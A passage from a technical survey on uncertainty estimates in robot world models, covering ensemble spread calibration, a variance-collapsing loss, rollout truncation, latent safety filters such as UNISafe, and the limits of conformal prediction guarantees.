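|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released RWM-U | 174 | 16% | 4.6% | 33% |
| Five heads on one trunk, retrained | 7.6 | 36% | 8% | 46% |
| Five separate models | 2.6 | 50% | 15% | 60% |

Separate training helped at every stage, but even the separate models fell short of 68%. Errors that all members share don't add to the spread, which is how most of the avoidable loss was hidden in the language-model ensembles. Some of the shortfall may also be aleatoric, because the test compares the spread with actual errors, which include noise.

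At 100 steps with the mean fed back, separate training halved the ratio of error to spread. The spread was 1.65 times as large and the error was smaller by a factor of 1.23, so part of the improvement came from better predictions. The separate models also had 3.5 times as many parameters in total. At equal size, the improvement was not statistically significant.

The last two rows of the table come from only four trajectories in two episodes. In a larger check on 20 held-out trajectories, separate rollouts gave 42% coverage for heads on one trunk and 48% for ensembles of three separate models. The released model covers more trajectories, but nobody has recorded whether it was trained on them. All the data come from one robot with one gait on flat ground. RWM-U has only about 2 million parameters, one five-thousandth as many as the hypothetical 10-billion-parameter model.

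The released model's figures may be unusual too. When *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* tested the model on newly collected data from the same type of robot, it did no better than always predicting the average state.

Singh did not train a policy, so the test does not show how much a spread of the wrong size would harm one. A larger penalty weight could compensate for a constant error in scale. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation* trained policies in a similar model, using the spread as a penalty. A larger weight narrowed the gap between the reward in the model and the reward in a simulator, but also lowered the reward in the model.

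### A loss that favours zero variance

Each RWM-U head also predicts a standard deviation $\sigma$ for the next state, which is meant to capture aleatoric uncertainty. In the released model it was about 1,800 times smaller than the error after one step. The developers took the low values as a sign that the environment has little randomness, but Singh traced them to the loss. Training draws a sample $\mu + \sigma\epsilon$ from the predicted Gaussian and penalises its squared distance from the true value $y$. Averaged over the noise $\epsilon$, the loss is

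$$\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[(\mu + \sigma\epsilon - y)^2\big] = (\mu - y)^2 + \sigma^2,$$

which is always lowest at $\sigma = 0$. Suppose a mug's slip varies around the predicted mean with a standard deviation of 1 mm. The correct value, $\sigma = 1$, gives an average loss of 2, while $\sigma = 0$ gives a loss of 1. The usual Gaussian loss, $\ln\sigma + (\mu-y)^2/2\sigma^2$, is lowest on average at $\sigma = 1$.

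Singh confirmed this on artificial data with known noise. The implemented loss produced a $\sigma$ that was about 22 times too small and did not change with the noise. With the Gaussian loss, which the released code contains but does not use, the typical $\sigma$ was 98% of the true value.

The error does not affect RWM-U's penalty, which ignores $\sigma$. It would affect anyone who used $\sigma$ to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. The error seems rare, since only one of ten other public codebases with the same type of head offered this loss, and only as an option.

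### Rescaling by horizon

Multiplying the spread by a constant cannot repair RWM-U's coverage, because the required factor grows during the rollout. For the released model, it was 6.6 at one step, 31 over 100 steps and 42 over 368. Singh fitted a separate factor for each horizon on nine episodes and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for every episode:

| Forecast steps | Uncorrected | One factor, fitted at 1 step | A factor for each horizon | A factor for each horizon, within two standard deviations |
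|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 69% | 69% | 86% |
| 8 | 10% | 51% | 68% | 85% |
| 100 | 4.6% | 27% | 68% | 84% |
| 368 | 3.6% | 21% | 68% | 84% |
| Gaussian target | 68% | 68% | 68% | 95% |

Using a separate factor for each horizon restored coverage at one standard deviation but not at two. Over 100 steps, 16% of the errors were larger than two standard deviations, more than three times the share expected under a Gaussian distribution. A single factor per horizon cannot correct both the centre and the tails of the distribution. This matters to an operator who wants to keep the chance of a spill below 1 in 100, because that chance depends on how often large errors occur.

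For retrained models on episodes they had never seen, overall coverage at 100 steps was 67%, very close to the target. But this was because errors in both directions cancelled in the average. Only 72 of 180 checks, each on one held-out part of the data at one horizon, counted as calibrated. Factors fitted on one model also generally failed on another, so a developer would have to refit them after each training run. Because the recorded actions all come from one policy, none of these tests covers the unusual movements that a planner might find.

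### When every member omits the same thing

In *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (November 2026), Kwon, Delavari and colleagues trained a recurrent latent model with five heads in the CARLA driving simulator and found that the spread failed even as a ranking. The "posterior" in the title is the model's internal state after processing the current camera image, not a distribution over weights. The "prior" is the state predicted without an image, as in a rollout.

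Kwon and colleagues trained a small classifier to detect an obstacle ahead from the internal state. They tested it on 200 driving sequences, half of them with an obstacle, and then on rollouts that started from the same states. A score of 0.5 is guessing:

| Internal state | Detection score of the classifier |
|---|---|
| With the current image | 0.85 |
| After 1 predicted step | 0.79 |
| After 5 | 0.77 |
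| After 10 | 0.74 |
| After 15 | 0.71 |

Disagreement among the five heads barely distinguished rollouts with an obstacle from those without, scoring 0.52 after one step and 0.51 after 15. The planner therefore received no warning as the obstacle faded from its predictions. The car avoided all 28 obstacles in the main test, where the planner had their coordinates from the simulator, but none of nine in a separate comparison without the coordinates.

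The study examined one trained model. The classifier learned only from states that included an image, so part of its decline may reflect unfamiliar inputs instead of lost information. The comparison without coordinates also removed several other aids. Heads that all predict an obstacle correctly should agree, so low disagreement is not always a fault. It is dangerous here because the heads also agreed while the information was disappearing.

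As with feature collapse, heads on a shared trunk cannot disagree about an obstacle that is missing from the trunk's predicted state. Separately trained members can also all omit the obstacle if they learn from the same data with the same loss. An obstacle that covers 20 pixels of a 64 by 64 image is only 0.5% of the image, so omitting it adds little to the training loss. If few training sequences contain obstacles, predicting an empty road may give every member the lowest average loss.

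No rollout scheme can reveal uncertainty through disagreement if the ensemble members all make the same prediction. If both members in the sliding-mug example predicted no movement, the spread would be zero in all three schemes, even though the real mug would have slid 12 mm after three steps.

### Stopping a rollout at a threshold

Some uses of the spread work even if its size is wrong. For example, an algorithm can stop a rollout once the spread exceeds a threshold, and if the spread is too small by a constant factor, lowering the threshold corrects for this.

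Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024), in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, use such a threshold when a policy learns from simulated experience. They prove that, as long as rollouts stay in a region where the model is accurate,

$$\text{real return} \ge \text{return in the model} - 2\, r_{\max} \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t (t+1)\, \Delta,$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\Delta$ is the largest one-step error in the region, measured as the total variation distance between the real and predicted distributions. For 100 steps without discounting, the sum is $5{,}050\,\Delta$. To guarantee that the loss stays below a tenth of the highest possible return, $\Delta$ would have to be at most about 0.001.

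Nobody can measure $\Delta$ directly, so the algorithm substitutes ensemble disagreement, which assumes that the members' predictions are accurate when they agree. The driving study shows how that assumption can fail.

A limit on the uncertainty of each step also misses small errors that add up. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish et al., 2026) therefore adds a limit on the total uncertainty over the rollout. The paper measures how much uncertainty about the real outcome remains once the model has produced a sample. For a single quantity with aleatoric variance $a$ and epistemic variance $b$, the remaining variance is $ab/(a+b)$. It is zero when the members agree and rises towards $a$ as they move apart. On a small unicycle robot, the method outperformed a conventional predictive controller after 11 minutes of real-world practice.

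The formula requires a sound estimate of $a$. If $\sigma$ has collapsed, as in RWM-U, $a$ is almost zero and so is the remaining variance, however much the members disagree, so the rollout would never stop. Frauenknecht and colleagues exclude this case by assuming the model does not underestimate aleatoric uncertainty. They also assume the members' predictions are right on average.

*Adaptive Rollout Truncation* (September 2026) uses a threshold while training the world model itself. Long rollouts consist mostly of errors early in training, so the algorithm stops each rollout when the spread of the five heads exceeds a fixed threshold, with a minimum of 4 steps and a maximum of 32. After a short warm-up, it sets the threshold from the spread at the second forecast step. The rollouts get longer as the heads begin to agree.

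The table compares this with fixed rollout lengths on ANYmal D. The errors are in standard deviations of the data, and the last column counts the rollout steps during training:

| Training method | Error over 32 steps | Error over 160 steps | Rollout steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 32 steps | 0.314 | 0.429 | 3,250 |
| 8 steps after warm-up | 0.274 | 0.458 | 1,090 |
| RWM-U, reimplemented | 0.321 | 0.419 | 4,800 |
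| Stopped by the spread | 0.288 | 0.389 | 924 |

Using the spread to decide when to stop rollouts took 72% fewer rollout steps than always using 32, and it gave the lowest error over 160 steps. Training on 8 steps was better for short forecasts but worse for long ones. Dropout was a less practical way to produce the spread because it lengthened the training rollouts only at a dropout rate of 0.8.

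The benefit came from the schedule of rollout lengths. New models trained with a recording of that schedule, without measuring any uncertainty, were just as accurate. The spread was useful because it found a good schedule without manual tuning, and to do this it only has to fall as the model improves. The threshold does not guarantee any level of accuracy for a rollout that a robot will act on. The paper suggests that a conformal threshold, set using errors on held-out rollouts, could provide a coverage guarantee, but it does not test such a threshold.

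## Safety filters and conformal calibration

An operator can also use a threshold on the spread to decide when a robot should stop following its planner. A safety filter checks each proposed action before the robot executes it and substitutes a backup action if the proposed one could lead to failure. Conformal calibration is a statistical method for setting such thresholds from recorded errors.

### A value function inside the world model

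A latent safety filter works on the world model's internal state $z$, also called the latent state. A classifier trained on labelled recordings returns a margin $\ell(z)$, which is negative if the state is a failure, such as spilled coffee. The filter then needs to know whether a failure is still avoidable. Reinforcement learning inside the world model estimates this as a value,

$$V(z) = \min\big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\big\},$$

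where $z'$ is the predicted next state after action $a$. Suppose the arm is swinging a full mug, and the margins under the best possible actions are 0.8 now, 0.4 after one step and −0.2 after two. The value is already −0.2, because the arm can no longer prevent the spill. The filter therefore has to intervene earlier. It allows an action only if the predicted next state has a value above a small threshold, and otherwise uses the action with the highest value.

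The value is only as reliable as the predictions it is computed from. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* describes a world model of a simulated car, trained on data that never showed the car entering a forbidden zone. When the model predicted a drive into the zone, the car jumped to a safe place in the predicted images, so the drive looked harmless.

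### UNISafe

The same study proposes UNISafe, which treats unfamiliar predictions as failures:

1. Train a recurrent latent world model and the failure classifier on recorded trajectories, then freeze the world model.
2. Train five small networks to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. Each returns a Gaussian distribution.
3. Compute a disagreement score $u$ with the formula for mutual information, but using a type of entropy (Rényi entropy) that has an exact formula here.
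4. For each held-out trajectory, find the score that 95% of its steps stay below. With 100 trajectories, set the threshold $\epsilon$ to the 96th smallest of these values.
5. Replace the margin by $\min\{\ell(z),\, \kappa(\epsilon - u)\}$, where $\kappa$ is a positive constant, and learn the value function with this new margin.

If even the backup action scores above the threshold, the robot can stop and ask for help.

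The fourth step guarantees that, with probability at least 95%, a new trajectory of the same kind has at least 95% of its steps below the threshold. This limits false alarms but not how often an unfamiliar step goes unnoticed, since even an infinitely high threshold would satisfy the guarantee.

In simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The results cover 1,000 starting positions:

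| Filter | Success | Failure | Neither | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent filter without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, using only the variance of the mean predictions | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failures but still failed in one attempt out of five. The simpler score prevented slightly more failures by stalling the arm much more often.

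On a real robot arm, the researchers replayed 50 recorded Jenga attempts in which the tower had collapsed. The tower collapsed in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and in 82% with the filter that ignored uncertainty. Because all the recorded attempts had failed, this test does not measure how often UNISafe interrupts safe play.

The size of the score mattered as well as its ranking. In a version of the car problem with no failures in the training data, the filter recognised 95% of unsafe states at the calibrated threshold and 43% with the threshold 0.3 higher.

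### Whose ignorance the score measures

The filter's predictions come from the world model, which is a separate network from the five small predictors and was trained with a different objective. The predictors' disagreement shows only how well the recordings determine the next latent state for those five networks, so the world model can be wrong about a step on which all five agree.

Separate predictors save compute and avoid a problem that arises when a recurrent latent model is itself an ensemble, which is that each member has to predict latent states that keep changing during training. In the car problem, such an ensemble kept 92.5% of drives safe, compared with 96.7% for the separate predictors.

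Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, tested similar predictors on four simulated control tasks. They started 50-step rollouts from familiar and unfamiliar states and compared the predicted body positions with the simulator's. From unfamiliar states, the disagreement began high but soon fell to the familiar level, while the position error kept growing. The rollouts had drifted back towards latent states common in training. UNISafe is partly protected because its value function keeps the lowest margin along the rollout, so one early alarm is enough. But errors also grew in rollouts from familiar states, where the disagreement stayed low throughout.

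The image encoder can omit information about danger, so that neither the world model nor the predictors receive it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Safe World Models* that two histories can lead to the same predicted reward yet differ in something that determines which action is safe. In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) construct an extreme case in which the latent model is exact and every latent signal indicates safety, while the physical state becomes arbitrarily unsafe. They prove that no monitor that uses only the encoder's output can detect this failure.

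### Split conformal prediction

UNISafe's threshold comes from split conformal prediction, which turns any model's past errors into an interval. "Split" means that the errors come from calibration data that the model did not train on. Suppose a world model predicts how far a mug slips, and its errors on nine calibration lifts, in order of size, are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 12 mm. For $n$ errors and an allowed miss rate $\alpha$, the method takes the error with rank

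$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

For an 80% interval, $k = 10 \times 0.8 = 8$, and the eighth-smallest error is 7 mm. If the model predicts a slip of 10 mm for the next lift, the interval runs from 3 to 17 mm. A 90% interval uses the ninth-smallest error, 12 mm. A 95% interval would need a tenth error, but there are only nine lifts, so the interval is infinitely wide. A finite interval that limits misses to 1 in 100 needs at least 99 calibration lifts.

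The guarantee is

$$P\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\big) \ge 1-\alpha,$$

where $C$ is the interval, $X_{n+1}$ the new input and $Y_{n+1}$ its outcome. It holds if the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the ten ranks, and eight of those ranks fall inside the 80% interval. The model can be bad and the noise can have any distribution.

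But the probability is an average over possible calibration sets and new cases. With nine independent calibration lifts, about 7% of such sets would produce an "80%" interval that covers fewer than 60% of later lifts. The guarantee also does not hold for glossy mugs alone, or for any one mug.

### A policy that chooses its own states

A planner breaks exchangeability because it does not choose its movements at random from the calibration data. Suppose an interval covers each of ten possible movements independently with probability 0.8. If the planner always picks the movement with the largest error, because the error makes that movement look best, the interval covers the chosen movement with probability $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. Real planners don't always pick the movement with the largest error, but they search thousands of candidates.

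A filter also changes the data, since each backup action may lead to states that are missing from the calibration trajectories. Even without a planner, successive steps of a trajectory depend on each other. UNISafe handles this dependence by treating whole trajectories as exchangeable, but that does not help if the new trajectory comes from a different policy than the calibration trajectories.

### What a poor uncertainty score costs

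Developers can make conformal intervals wider for difficult inputs by dividing each calibration error by an uncertainty score $s(x)$. If $q$ is the resulting threshold, the interval for a new input is $\hat y(x) \pm q\,s(x)$. Like $\beta_t$ in the calibrated-model condition, $q$ corrects a score that is too small by the same factor everywhere. A score that fails to distinguish easy from hard inputs is a much bigger problem, because $q$ multiplies every score by the same amount and so cannot correct it.

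Suppose 80% of lifts are easy, with a Gaussian error whose standard deviation is 1 mm, and 20% are hard, with a standard deviation of 5 mm. With many calibration lifts, the 90% intervals are:

| | Easy lifts | Hard lifts | All lifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate score: interval | ±1.6 mm | ±8.2 mm | |
| Accurate score: coverage | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Same score for every lift: interval | ±3.4 mm | ±3.4 mm | |
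| Same score for every lift: coverage | 99.9% | 50% | 90% |

Both scores satisfy the conformal guarantee, but the poor one gives intervals that are twice as wide as necessary on easy lifts and miss the true value on half of the hard ones.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *CLAPS*, build a score from a last-layer Laplace approximation:

$$s(x)^2 = h^2(x) + \phi(x)^\top \Sigma\, \phi(x).$$

The network learns the noise variance $h^2(x)$, and the second term is the epistemic variance of the final layer. Training examples with more noise count for less in $\Sigma$. In an artificial problem, one region was rare in the training data but more common in the calibration and test data:

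| Score | Coverage overall | Coverage in the rare region | Width there relative to a common region with equal noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 89.9% | 84.0% | 1.0 |
| How unusual the features are | 90.0% | 79.1% | 1.05 |
| Learned noise only | 90.0% | 90.2% | 4.4 |
| CLAPS | 89.9% | 89.9% | 4.4 |

The learned noise accounts for almost all of the improvement. The true noise was the same in both regions, so the learned noise term, which was meant to capture aleatoric uncertainty, had evidently absorbed some of the network's own error. On eight real datasets, adding the Laplace term narrowed the intervals by 1.3% on average without a clear change in coverage. Feature collapse affects CLAPS as it does other last-layer methods.

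Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measured the cost of poor features for a safety filter. A ball had to roll through a maze in which a block, visible only in the camera image, stood in a different place each time. They calibrated each filter to accept about 2% of hazardous actions:

| Input to the filter | All hazards accepted | Hazards caused by the block accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
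|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model's latent state | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30% | 39% |
| Separate encoder trained on safety labels | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16% | 72% |

The world model's latent state no longer encoded the block, so its filter missed many of the hazards the block caused and compensated by refusing more of the safe actions. The acceptance and refusal rates come from random actions in one simulated maze, so the 2% level does not apply to actions chosen by a planner.

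### Adaptive conformal inference

Adaptive conformal inference drops the exchangeability condition by adjusting the intervals during operation. After each step the system observes the true outcome and updates its working miss rate:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t),$$

where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the last interval missed and 0 otherwise. The next interval uses the $1-\alpha_{t+1}$ quantile of past errors. With a target $\alpha$ of 0.2 and a step size $\lambda$ of 0.05, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.04, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.01.

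For any sequence of outcomes, if $\alpha_t$ starts at $\alpha$,

$$\Big|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \mathrm{err}_t - \alpha\Big| \le \frac{\max\{\alpha, 1-\alpha\}+\lambda}{T\lambda}.$$

With these settings the right side is $17/T$, so the bound allows an average miss rate of up to 37% after 100 steps and 21.7% after 1,000. It does not restrict when the misses happen. Intervals that are infinitely wide on four steps out of five and empty on the fifth would also give a long-run miss rate of 20%.

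Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) apply this update to a latent filter's value function in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*. Their method, ACoFi, checks how far each value exceeds a new estimate made after the next observation, and raises the filter's threshold when the gap is large. They describe the result as a soft guarantee. It limits how often the learned value falls below its predicted bound, but it does not limit how often the robot fails.

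### A filter based on observed prediction errors

In September 2026, Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, proposed a filter that measures the world model's own errors. At each step it does the following:

1. Encode the new camera image as $z_t$ and compute its distance from the earlier prediction, $e_t = \lVert z_t - \hat z_t\rVert_2$.
2. Use the adaptive update to choose a radius $q_{t+1}$ from the errors so far, up to a maximum $q_{\max}$ set by split conformal calibration on whole trajectories.
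3. Predict the next latent state and search all states within that radius for the lowest value $V$.
4. Switch to the backup action if this lowest value is at or below the threshold.

The method needs no ensemble. Its uncertainty comes from errors that have already happened, whether their cause is epistemic or aleatoric.

In one simulation, a car entered a slippery zone that was absent from the training data, where it moved 1.5 times as fast as expected. UNISafe's score stayed below its threshold until the collision because the predictors all predicted the old dynamics. ACoFi's error stayed at zero for several steps because its value function had been trained on the same wrong model. The distance $e_t$ rose immediately, and the new filter steered the car away.

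On a simulated arm with deliberately mismatched timing or delayed images, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but its score crossed the threshold so often that the arm frequently stalled. The new filter completed more tasks and failed less often than the other two latent filters.

Cao and Bansal also made 480 runs on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When the camera images were 10 steps old, about two thirds of a second, their filter rescued twice as many failing throws as the best competing filter. With current images and ordinary throws, all the filters rescued many. Searching for the lowest value raised the computing time from about 17 to 40 milliseconds per step, within the 67 available.

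The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results might suggest. With the settings used on the real arm, it covers at least 75% of trajectories, and on those the error may exceed the radius in up to a fraction $0.45 + 17/T$ of steps. It also assumes that new trajectories are exchangeable with the calibration ones, and the filter's interventions can violate this assumption.

The filter is also reactive. It starts with the maximum radius, but the radius shrinks after a long run of accurate predictions, so the first lift of a mug with a slick coating would get little protection. If the encoder doesn't represent the coating, $e_t$ may stay small even as the mug begins to slip.

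### Average guarantees and bounds at every state

The calibrated-model condition in safe reinforcement learning requires one error bound to hold for all states and actions together. The guarantees in this section are averages of different kinds:

| Guarantee | What it limits | What it averages over | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction | Chance of a miss | Calibration sets and new cases | Exchangeable cases |
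| UNISafe's threshold | False alarms | Familiar trajectories | Exchangeable trajectories |
| Adaptive conformal inference | Share of misses | Time steps | An observed outcome after each step |
| Calibrated model | Error at every state and action | Only the chance that the whole bound fails | A valid bound, which nobody can verify for a large network |

If the bound holds everywhere, a planner can search without limit, because the bound also covers the movement it selects. The advantage of such a bound also grows with the length of the task. In the Guaranteed Safe AI example, a 1% error rate per step left only about a 60% guarantee over 50 steps, whereas a bound that holds everywhere with 99% probability leaves a 1% chance of error for the whole task.

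Latent filters are based on classical reachability analysis, which can provide state-by-state guarantees against worst-case disturbances but usually needs known equations of motion and an exactly known state. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) removes the need for an exact state by enlarging the unsafe set by the robot's current uncertainty about its state, so that each certified state is safe with a chosen probability. That uncertainty comes from noisy sensors, and a learned world model would add uncertainty about the dynamics.
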